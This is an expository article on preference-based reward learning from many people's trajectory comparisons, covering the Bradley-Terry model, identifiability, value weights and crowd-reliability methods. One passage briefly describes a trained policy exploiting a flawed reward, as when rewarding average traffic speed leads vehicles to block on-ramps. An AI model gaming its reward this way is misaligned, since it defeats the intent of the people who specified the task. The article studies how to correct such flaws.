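# Learning a shared reward function from many people's comparisons of trajectories

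## Trajectory comparisons, rewards and values

Reward learning from comparisons is a family of machine learning methods for training an agent when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People watch two examples of behaviour and say which is better. From their answers, a program infers a reward function, a rule that scores the agent's actions. A training procedure then adjusts the agent until its behaviour scores highly in total. Researchers call this approach preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have used it on simulated robots and video games, and developers of language models use it to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer.

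Much of the basic theory assumes that the comparisons come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. When people want different things, as they often do, someone has to decide what the learned rewards represent.

### States, actions and scores

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation of route choice on part of Shanghai's road network. Each state is the stretch of road a car is on, and each action is the choice of the next stretch. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to end, so in this simulation it is a whole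 trip. A language model's response is also a trajectory, in which the actions are words or pieces of words and the state is the text so far.

A reward function r gives each action in each state a number. The score S of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers along the way:

S = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …

Some researchers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and it may be partly random. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected score.

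All of this requires a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, whose reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings. An engineer can try a simple formula that roughly captures the goal, but an agent that maximises it will often behave in ways the engineer doesn't want. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, which rules out controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Having a person give every reward directly would take too much human time, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

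To get around this, they had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the judgements. Earlier researchers had tried the idea on small problems with hand-coded features; the 2017 work applied it to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy produced trajectories and trained on the reward model's output. The program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from these trajectories and showed them to a person, who could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program discarded the pair. The program also kept refitting the reward model to all the answers so far.

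The judges were real people, who took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment used between half an hour and five hours of their time. They gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. On some tasks the agent did better than one trained on the true reward. It also learned behaviours with no obvious reward formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's own account of the work, reports that the backflip took 900 bits of feedback from a human evaluator.

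For the benchmark tasks, contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of the task before they compared trajectories. The reward therefore represented what the writer of the description wanted, and a disagreement between two contractors could only mean that one of them had made a mistake. If people were instead asked what they themselves want, without a description, they could disagree without either being mistaken.

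### From two scores to a probability

To get from answers to rewards, a program needs an assumption about how scores produce answers. People are not perfectly consistent, so the assumption takes the form of a probability. Suppose a participant (a person who compares trajectories, or a simulated stand-in for one) looks at trajectories A and B with scores S(A) and S(B). Give each trajectory the weight exp(S), which is always positive and grows with the score, and let the participant choose each trajectory with a probability in proportion to its weight:

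p = exp(S(A)) / (exp(S(A)) + exp(S(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(S(A)) gives

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, and the assumption is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

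The program now looks for the reward function under which the actual answers were most probable. Write y = 1 if the participant preferred A, y = 0 if the participant preferred B, and y = 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

and the program adjusts the reward function until the sum of these losses over all comparisons is as small as it can make it.

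If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the participant chooses A is p = 0.731. If the participant chooses A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the participant chooses B, only the second term counts, and the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is p − y, which is −0.269 if the participant chooses A and 0.731 if they choose B, so the less expected answer has a larger effect on the difference. Over repeated answers, the slopes sum to zero when p equals the observed frequency of choosing A. If a participant sees the same pair four times and picks A three times, and nothing else constrains the two scores, the fitted probability is p = 0.75, which corresponds to a difference of log 3, or about 1.10. The size of the fitted difference therefore depends on how consistently participants choose one trajectory,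 since they never state how much they prefer it.

The unmodified model assumes that a participant almost never errs once the scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people press the wrong button at some constant rate, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random. This changes the probability p to 0.9p + 0.05, which can never exceed 0.95.

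A more basic worry is that people's choices may not come from scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when the Bradley-Terry model can hold. The odds of preferring A to B must equal a ratio h(A)/h(B), where h gives each option a positive number that doesn't depend on what the option is compared with. Someone who prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, must then prefer A to C at 9 to 1. Someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A cannot satisfy the condition. When the answers violate it, minimising the loss still yields a reward function. Pukdee and colleagues show that this is the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,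 a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Two teams that study the same person but ask about different pairs can therefore end up with different rewards.

### What one person's answers leave open

Even a single, perfectly consistent participant's comparisons do not determine a unique reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, no matter how much data there is. By their test, this ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result, such as the same best policy.

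Most of what the answers leave open passes that test. Only differences between scores enter the model, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's score changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues simply rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero. (Some care is necessary where trajectories vary in length. A constant bonus per step is invisible in comparisons of equally long clips, yet it pays an agent to keep an episode going.)

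The scale of the rewards is also undetermined. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, writes the choice probability with a temperature, a number that divides the score difference and represents how noisy the participant's choices are. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. A participant who weighs two values at 0.7 and 0.3 with a temperature of 0.1 therefore has the same choice probabilities as one who weighs them at 7 and 3 with a temperature of 1. Researchers fix the scale by convention, for example by requiring the weights to sum to one. This loses nothing when modelling one person, but whether two people's scales are comparable is a much harder question.

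Comparisons can also leave the timing of rewards within a trajectory undetermined. If a firefighter earns one extra point on entering a building and loses it on leaving, every trajectory that starts and ends outside keeps the same score. Comparisons of such trajectories therefore cannot reveal whether the extra point exists. Potential shaping generalizes this example. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the process ends, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, leaving only −Φ of the starting state if the trajectory reaches an end state. As Skalse and colleagues recall, potential shaping never changes which policies are best, so an engineer who only wants a good policy can ignore it.

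Gaps in the data are a more serious problem. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, restates the classical condition that the answers fix the scores up to a constant only if the comparisons link all the options together. If a participant has compared rescues only with other rescues and training drills only with other drills, the data don't show how the two kinds rank against each other, but the reward model will still produce a ranking.

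Comparisons also leave out the reason for a preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, note that a comparison carries at most one bit, and describe a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training pair the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the participant always prefers the large one. A reward model that uses only colour fits every answer, but it may give a small red box a higher reward than a large blue one. This ambiguity fails the test of Skalse and colleagues, because the rewards that fit the data lead to different behaviour once the boxes change colour.

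### Values, groundings and value systems

One way to get at the missing reason is to ask people which trajectory is better for safety, comfort or speed, as well as which is better overall. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, and their vocabulary is useful well beyond their algorithm.

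A value, in this vocabulary, starts out as a mere label, such as "sustainability". The grounding says what each label means in a given setting. It consists of a ranking of trajectories for each value, or of a reward function for each value that produces such a ranking. A participant's value system is the relative importance that he or she gives to the values, usually a set of weights that sum to one. Multiplying each value's reward by its weight and adding up gives that participant's own reward function. (Papers in this area often call the participants "agents", which invites confusion with the agent in training.)

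The paper on individual value systems gives an example of a driver choosing between a short route through the city centre and a longer one by motorway. The centre and motorway routes score −1.8 and −2.1 on efficiency (negative travel time), and −2.0 and −1.2 on sustainability (negative fuel use). The driver weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, so the totals are −5.6 for the centre and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver takes the motorway, even though it is less efficient, because the saving in fuel outweighs the lost time despite the lower weight on sustainability.

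Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units of the grounding. In the same example, if we measure fuel in a unit twice as large, the routes score −1.0 and −0.6 on sustainability. With the weights still at 2 to 1, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver now prefers the centre. "Efficiency matters twice as much" therefore has no definite meaning until the unit of each value is fixed.

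The weighted sum is a strict assumption, as its users admit. It implies that a large enough gain on one weighted value can always make up for a loss on another. It does not fit a participant who would never trade a life for any amount of property, unless the weight on life is so much larger that property barely affects the total.

Two people can disagree about values in two ways. They may mean different things by the same value. For example, one person calls a rota fair if everybody does the same amount of work, while another looks for balanced give and take. Or they may agree on what fairness and efficiency mean in the case at hand but differ over which matters more. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that nearly all disagreement is about importance, so a society can share one grounding while its members hold different value systems. They cite medicine as a field where people largely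 agree on what the values mean. Their tests on trajectories use simulated participants who share a grounding by construction, so those tests cannot show how common such agreement is.

### Ten people and a burning building

One simulation concerns firefighters in a burning high-rise and uses two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following good practice, such as containing a fire only with adequate equipment. Proximity means saving as many lives as possible under any conditions. Evacuating the occupants serves proximity well, but it goes against professionalism when the fire is fierce and the crew knows little about the building.

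A much smaller version with illustrative numbers shows the difficulty. A fire crew can follow procedure (P), attempt a rescue at any cost (R), or take a middle course (M). Ten participants compare the courses. They agree on how well each course serves the values "procedure" and "rescue", but they weigh the values differently. Six give procedure a weight of 0.7 and rescue 0.3, and the other four give procedure 0.1 and rescue 0.9.

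| Course | Procedure | Rescue | Score for each of the six | Score for each of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: follow procedure | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| M: middle course | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R: rescue at any cost | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For one of the six, for example, M scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6. The six rank the courses P, M, R and the four rank them R, M, P, so everyone ranks M second.

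Participants answer more consistently at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 1, one of the six prefers P to M with probability 0.52. At 0.1, the same participant prefers P to M with probability 0.73 and P to R with probability 0.98. Enough comparisons from any one group would easily recover that group's ranking and, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the gaps between its scores.

A problem arises when the crew needs one policy. The loss formula includes y and p but not who answered, so a program that minimises it over all ten people's comparisons treats them as one inconsistent person's answers. More data will not help, because it will only confirm that the six and the four want opposite things. Neither group has made a mistake, and no task description defines the right answer, so it is unclear whose reward the program learns.

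Researchers have taken four approaches to learning rewards from many people's comparisons. Some fit a single pooled reward function to all the comparisons, ignoring who made them. Its ranking of the options is closely related to the Borda count, the average share of participants who prefer an option to each of the others. Others hold that people share the meanings of values but prioritize them differently, and they sort participants into a few clusters, each with its own value system. Others learn separate rewards for different people or groups and combine them with an explicit welfare rule, such as the sum or the minimum of everyone's scores. Still others use no fixed groups and keep a range of possible rewards, any of which might be right for the next person.

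## Collecting comparisons from many people

Before a program can fit a reward, someone has to decide what to ask, whom to ask and what to show them. Each decision limits what the reward can represent. With the ten people judging the burning building, for example, what the reward can represent depends heavily on whether the record includes who gave each answer.

### The question

Asking participants to compare trajectories on each value, as well as overall, lets researchers distinguish how well participants think each trajectory serves a value from how much they care about that value. It also takes more of participants' time, since comparing a pair on three values and then overall requires four answers instead of one.

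Different people can also answer different questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their work on individual value systems, assume that experts judge trajectories on one value at a time, using meanings that the whole society accepts. The program then infers how much weight each participant gives each value from the trajectories they choose to follow. This spares participants many questions, but someone who disagrees with the experts about what sustainability means has no way to show it, and the program can only account for that person's choices with unusual weights.

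The experts' answers in this scheme are graded. Instead of naming the better trajectory, an expert gives a number y between 0 and 1 for how far A is ahead of B on the value in question. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into y, but y is now a measurement and no longer a probability. An answer of 0.73 means that A leads by 1, and the expert would give the same answer every time. Solving the formula for the difference gives

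S(A) − S(B) = log(y / (1 − y))

so one exact answer yields a difference that plain answers reveal only through repetition.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of p known features, such as fuel use and travel time. Each exact graded answer gives a linear equation in the p unknown weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that comparisons among p + 1 trajectories are enough to determine the reward if the differences in total features between one trajectory and each of the p others are linearly independent, so that no equation follows from the rest.

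The same algebra works for overall preferences. If we treat the procedure and rescue scores of the fire crew's three courses as two known features, three courses are enough. One of the six participants who favour procedure would give P a grade of 0.525 over M, and M a grade of 0.574 over R. These correspond to differences of 0.1 and 0.3, so with w₁ for the weight on procedure and w₂ for the weight on rescue,

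0.4 w₁ − 0.6 w₂ = 0.1

0.6 w₁ − 0.4 w₂ = 0.3

The only solution is 0.7 and 0.3, the participant's true weights. If the weights sum to one, two plain answers, P over M and M over R, would show only that procedure's weight is above 0.6.

With so few answers, however, a small error can change the solution substantially. If the participant says 0.55 instead of 0.525, the solution becomes 0.5 and 0, so rescue no longer counts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that in practice nobody knows whether the reward is linear or which trajectories to pick, so a real dataset should be much larger. Their simulations used 7,000 or 10,000 graded pairs per value.

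People can hardly state a preference as a precise number, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having them rate each trajectory on a scale and using the ratings in the formula in place of the scores. Ratings of 4 and 3 then give 0.73, and so do ratings of 2 and 1. Someone who uses the whole scale will seem to have stronger preferences than someone who stays near the middle, even if the two agree. The researchers also mention merging several people's plain answers into one y, which would then reflect the share of people who prefer A.

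### What a short clip leaves out

Short clips, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, are quick to judge and help the program work out which moments deserve a high reward. But the clips end before showing the consequences, and it isn't obvious how people account for what they don't see.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, compare three accounts of what people do. In the standard account, people add up the rewards within the clip and ignore everything else. In the regret model of Knox and colleagues, people judge each action by its advantage, which is

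A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the expected score from state s if the agent acts optimally, and Q*(s, a) is the expected score if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Dandekar and colleagues propose a third account, in which people judge each action by what they believe the trained system will do after the clip, rather than assuming it will act optimally.

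The three accounts can predict different choices between the same clips. Suppose an agent can take a safe step, which leads to a score of 0, or a risky step, after which it either wins 1 or loses 1. Each clip shows only the first step. Under the standard account, both clips score 0, so a participant picks the risky one half the time. Under the regret model, the participant assumes the agent will go on to win, so the risky step is better by 1 and the participant picks it with probability 0.73. A participant who believes the agent will lose 70% of the time expects the risky step to score −0.4 on average and picks it with probability 0.40.

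Showing whole trajectories removes much of this ambiguity. If every action has a fixed result and we ignore discounting, the advantage of an action equals its reward plus V* of the next state minus V* of the current one. Along a trajectory that runs to an end, the V* terms cancel except for the one at the start. Two complete trajectories from the same starting point therefore differ by the same amount under all three accounts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses preferences over whole trajectories because this limits the damage from a wrong model of how people choose. The cancellation is not exact when the results of actions are random, and some trajectories are too long to watch.

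Some evidence from real people suggests that their beliefs about a system affect how they compare its trajectories. Dandekar and colleagues showed participants pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group had seen no such video. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious trips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

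People's differing expectations complicate any attempt to infer values from their answers. Two participants may care equally about speed and safety but answer differently because only one of them expects the car to drive competently. A program based on the standard account will treat their different answers as a difference in values.

Wrong beliefs can also lower the quality of the trained policy. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and moved at random at a fixed rate. A simulated labeller held a belief about that rate, which could be wrong. At a rate of 50 per cent, policies scored −7.36 on average when the labeller knew the rate and −8.45 when it assumed the agent never moved at random. At a rate of 10 per cent, however, the wrong assumption led to a higher score (3.11) than the correct belief (1.47). Dandekar and colleagues advise researchers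 to show participants typical examples of the system's current behaviour before asking for preferences. They warn that choosing examples that hide the system's failures would be manipulation.

### Choosing what to show

A researcher can draw all the trajectories from a fixed collection or keep sampling from the policy as it learns. A fixed collection makes it easy to show everyone the same material, but it may lack the behaviour that matters later. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk. At first it mostly falls over. If people say only that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still, so they also need to compare less obvious cases, such as crawling forward and lying still.

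New trajectories are especially useful when a reward has a flaw that only a trained policy will exploit. For example, rewarding the average speed of traffic can lead vehicles to block motorway on-ramps. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill start from a hand-written reward like this one and correct it using preferences between pairs of trajectories. In each pair, one trajectory comes from the policy trained on the current reward and the other from an older or rule-based policy. With simulated answers, their method needed far fewer preferences than methods that learn a reward from scratch.

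Many programs also pick the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain under the current reward. A common method is to train several reward models on the same answers from different random starting points, then show people the pair on which the predictions vary most. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) adds a stricter test for answers without noise. Its program considers all the weights that fit the answers so far and looks for a pair that some of these weights rank one way and some the other. In the fire example, once a participant has chosen P over M, the weight on procedure must exceed 0.6. Every such weight also ranks M above R, so the program doesn't need to ask about M and R.

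Both methods assume that there is one reward to find. If six of ten people give answers that require a weight above 0.6 and the other four give answers that require a weight below it, no weight passes the strict test. The trained models still produce predictions, but with enough answers they will all give roughly the same intermediate probability that P is preferred to M. Because the models agree, the pair no longer counts as uncertain, even though the ten people still disagree. To learn about differences between people, a researcher has to pick pairs for each person separately or look for pairs on which the answers conflict.

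The pairs must also make it possible to tell the values apart. In the road simulation of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together. One simulated driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, but the program recovered 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights led to almost the same routes, so the error could not be detected from the driver's route choices. Comparisons between such routes would have the same weakness.

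One way around this is to invent trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose a few features, and a program then draws a total for each feature at random from a plausible range. A participant might compare a long, strict lockdown that has few critical cases with looser rules that have more. The two options differ in at most two features, which should make the trade-off easier to see. The method also suits tasks that nobody could watch, such as a simulated insulin treatment with 5,760 steps. So far, however, the answers have come from formulas and a language model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge trajectories that may be physically impossible.

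Kompatscher and colleagues ask people to compare groups of trajectories. Their program arranges all the sampled trajectories in a circular tree, with similar ones close together. The participant selects two groups, removes any trajectories that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program then forms pairs across the two groups, as many as the larger group has members, so that every trajectory appears in at least one pair. They also tried pairing every trajectory in one group with every trajectory in the other, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

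Kompatscher and colleagues tested the interface with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each person trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, giving feedback for 21 minutes with the new interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. They produced 86.7 per cent more preferences on average with groups, and 10.8 per cent of these were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent with pairs. The policies trained with groups also scored higher (1,043 against 648), but the researchers claim no statistical significance with so few participants. Some found the new interface more demanding.

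The 86.7 per cent increase is in pairs that the program formed, and people didn't judge each of these separately. A simulation with the same number of preferences for every method partly shows how useful such pairs are. Groups that the program chose by uncertainty led to worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user with access to the true scores did better than ordinary pairs, but not significantly.

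Group answers are also riskier when several values are at stake. A group of rescues may contain some that a participant admires and others that they find reckless, but a single answer covers them all. In the Hopper experiment, the instructions ranked moving to the right first and used height to break ties, so "wrong" had a clear meaning and a group of similar movements was usually good or bad as a whole.

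### Who answers, and what the record keeps

In some existing datasets, real people compare the behaviour of simulated robots and vehicles, but most of these datasets are small or come from few people. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses several of them to test a new loss function. The table lists these alongside the two studies with human participants described above.

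| Behaviour | Source | Who judged it | Amount | Can answers be traced to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, pairs and groups | Kompatscher and colleagues | 10 practitioners | 21 minutes per interface | Yes |
| Driving on roads | Dandekar and colleagues | 259 people, of whom the analysis covers 138 | 15 pairs each | Yes |
| Landing a spacecraft | Muslimani and colleagues | 1 of the researchers | 148 pairs | Yes, a single judge |
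| Hopper, ratings | Muslimani and colleagues | 6 or 7 people | about 5,700 derived pairs each | Yes |
| Reacher (a robot arm), ratings | Muslimani and colleagues | 6 or 7 people | about 9,900 derived pairs each | Yes |
| Racing, fast style | Muslimani and colleagues | Ranking by lap time | 1,429 pairs | Not applicable |
| Racing, aggressive and timid styles | Muslimani and colleagues | Ranking by collisions and similar measures | 118 pairs | Not applicable |

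The large numbers for Hopper and Reacher come from ratings of single trajectories, which Muslimani and colleagues converted into pairs. Someone who rates 100 trajectories produces up to 4,950 pairs, and about 140 ratings are enough for 9,900. Such pairs contain no more information than the ratings, and they can never show a person preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each rater and averaged the results, so they used the raters' identities but did not look for a shared reward.

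For the racing data, the researchers ranked trajectories from the game Gran Turismo 7 by lap time or by signs of aggression, such as collisions and leaving the track. These comparisons can show whether a program learns a given style, but they contain no disagreement between people. Among the collections in the table, the driving study comes closest to asking many people what they themselves want, but it has only 15 answers from each person.

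The number of answers per person matters because identities are useful only when a researcher can compare several answers from the same person. Suppose the ten people from the fire example each compare P with M and M with R, and answer without error. Six prefer P to M and M to R, and four prefer M to P and R to M. Without identities, the researcher knows only that 60 per cent chose P over M and 60 per cent chose M over R. Ten people with one shared reward, each choosing at random with those probabilities, would produce the same percentages on average.

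Recording who gave each answer makes it possible to tell the two crowds apart. Nobody in the divided crowd prefers both P and R to M, whereas on average 24 per cent of people in the uniform crowd would. An anonymous code for each person is enough, but it doesn't help if each person answers only one question.

Disagreement is easiest to see when people judge the same pairs. Giving each person different pairs covers more behaviour, but then a researcher needs a model to decide whether two people disagree or just saw different things. Sampling from the current policy makes it harder to show people the same pairs. In the Hopper experiment, the program retrained and generated new videos after every three-minute round, so the videos people saw depended on their own earlier answers.

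The choice of participants can decide the outcome. If a researcher recruits four people who favour procedure and six who favour rescue, instead of the reverse, the majority prefers R to P. People who answer quickly also have more influence on a pooled reward, unless the researcher limits or reweights their answers.

Quality checks also change the sample. Dandekar and colleagues kept 146 of their 259 participants after attention checks, then removed eight at random to make the groups equal. They also dropped answers given with less than extreme confidence, because in their experience low confidence often reflects inattention. In a collection meant to capture people's values, the same filter could remove answers from people who find a choice hard because they care about both sides.

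## One reward fitted to everyone's answers

The simplest way to learn from a crowd is to fit one reward to everyone's pooled comparisons. This doesn't require recording who gave each answer, so participants can stay anonymous, and each can answer as few as one question. It also produces the single reward needed to train one policy that has to serve everybody.

Pooling also averages out mistakes. Suppose fifteen participants judge the same pair and want the same thing, but each independently picks the wrong trajectory 30 per cent of the time. The majority will be wrong only 5 per cent of the time. A pooled fit gets a similar benefit without repeating questions. If the reward model gives similar trajectories similar scores, other people's answers about similar pairs can offset one person's mistake. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) criticise pooling at length in *AI Alignment From Social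 Choice Perspectives*, but grant that it has worked well on tasks where the evaluators largely agree.

### Weighting participants by their agreement

Plain pooling gives a careless participant's answers as much weight as a careful one's. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates each participant's reliability from the answers alone and weights the answers accordingly. It still learns one reward for the whole crowd, but unlike plain pooling, it requires knowing who gave each answer and having every participant answer every question. It also assumes that more than half of the participants judge by the same reward, apart from errors.

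The estimate comes from the spectral meta-learner, which Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, developed for combining classifiers of unknown accuracy. It relies on the fact that two accurate people whose mistakes are independent will often agree with each other, because each of them usually agrees with the truth. Write an answer as +1 if the participant prefers A and −1 if the participant prefers B, and let π be the participant's accuracy. If the better trajectory is equally likely to be A or B and nobody favours one position, the covariance between participants i and j is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Parisi and colleagues show that it equals

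(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

Suppose the first and second of three participants agree on 66 per cent of pairs, the first and third on 58 per cent, and the second and third on 54 per cent. The covariances are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The product of the two that involve the first participant, divided by the third, is 0.64. This equals (2π − 1)², where π is the first participant's accuracy, so 2π − 1 is 0.8 and π is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 for the second and third participants, without using any known correct answers.

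The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that all three participants are wrong more often than right. The program rules this out by assuming that most participants do better than chance. A larger crowd has more covariances than participants, so the program computes the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is roughly the list of weights whose products best match all the covariances.

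To merge the answers to a question, the program multiplies each answer by its participant's weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. If the first participant prefers A and the other two prefer B, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the merged answer is A. A majority vote would give B, but the first participant is right in 72 per cent of such cases.

The program then trains an ordinary reward model on the merged answers and trains the policy on that model's output. As the policy changes, the program picks new pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree and asks the whole crowd to compare them.

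Chhan and colleagues used only simulated participants. Most had error rates between 15 and 40 per cent, close to the 12 to 37 per cent that an earlier study had found in people. For a simulated walking robot, the researchers drew 300 random crowds, 100 each with 7, 11 and 15 participants. The spectral method made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90 per cent of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. In nearly all the crowds, it also made fewer errors than the best single participant. Its advantage over the majority vote tended to be larger when error rates varied more within the crowd.

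They then trained policies for three simulated robots, using two crowds of 15. In one crowd, the spectral method made about 4 percentage points fewer errors than a majority vote. Its policies scored higher on all three robots, and on two of them came close to policies trained on error-free answers. In the other crowd, the two methods made about the same number of errors, and their policies differed less. Each score is an average of only six runs, because the researchers did ten and dropped the best two and the worst two.

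The weights can also reveal a minority who judge by a different standard. In another simulation, 11 participants judged the Hopper robot by its forward speed and 4 by the height of its jumps. Early in training, the weights fell into two groups with a boundary near zero. The groups disappeared after more training, because faster trajectories now also had higher jumps, so the two groups of participants rarely disagreed.

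The researchers repeated this with 110 participants who favoured speed and 40 who favoured height. This time the program inferred the number of groups itself, by fitting bell curves to the weights and penalising extra curves. It found two groups early in training and one later. When it merged the answers within each of the two early groups, about 1 per cent of the minority's merged answers were wrong and none of the majority's were. Chhan and colleagues leave open how training should use such a finding.

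### Error or a different standard

Averaging helps when people share a standard but make mistakes in applying it, because adding participants brings the result closer to the right answer. It cannot settle a disagreement between people who hold different standards, as in the fire example.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version of the averaging argument. Suppose each answer is based on scores for the options, and each score is the option's average score plus a random deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets a mild further condition, a pooled fit ranks the options by their average scores. Many kinds of careless error produce deviations roughly like these.

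The fire crew's deviations differ in size between M and P. All ten participants score M at 0.6, so there is no deviation for M, but they score P at either 0.7 or 0.1. The deviations also aren't independent, because the participants who score P high score R low.

Estimating reliability makes matters worse for the four who favour rescue. If all ten answer without error, the six agree with one another and disagree with the four on every pair. The spectral method therefore gives the six an accuracy of 100 per cent and the four an accuracy of zero. The four have negative weights, so when they say that R is better than P, the program counts this as further evidence for P.

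Parisi and colleagues designed their method to withstand a "cartel", a group of classifiers that aims at a false target. In their simulations, it worked almost perfectly when a fifth of the classifiers belonged to the cartel, but every method they tried failed once the cartel was too large. Chhan and colleagues keep the mathematics but redefine the cartel as a minority with different goals, so their method treats such a minority the same way as a group trying to deceive.

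Other methods build reliability into the Bradley-Terry model. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate one set of rewards for a fixed list of items together with a competency β for each worker:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(S(A) − S(B))))

Here β works like one divided by the temperature, except that it can be negative. A value of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 describes someone who answers at random, and −1 describes an adversary who tends to give the opposite of the right answer. The method doesn't need questions with known answers, and it performed well despite random and adversarial workers in the researchers' tests on real and synthetic data.

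Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use the same formula for trajectories and allow each participant to judge different pairs. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers in the fire example fit "six reliable people and four adversaries" exactly as well as "four reliable people and six adversaries". In their method, the reward starts at zero and every participant initially has equal influence, so the larger group determines the direction of the reward. The β values of the two groups move apart only after that. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time.

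Someone with moderate views can also look unreliable. Suppose an eleventh participant weighs procedure and rescue equally, scoring P at 0.5, M at 0.6 and R at 0.5. This person agrees with the six that M is better than R but, unlike them, prefers M to P. If the fitted rewards are evenly spaced, these two answers cancel and the person's estimated β is zero, the same as for someone who clicks at random.

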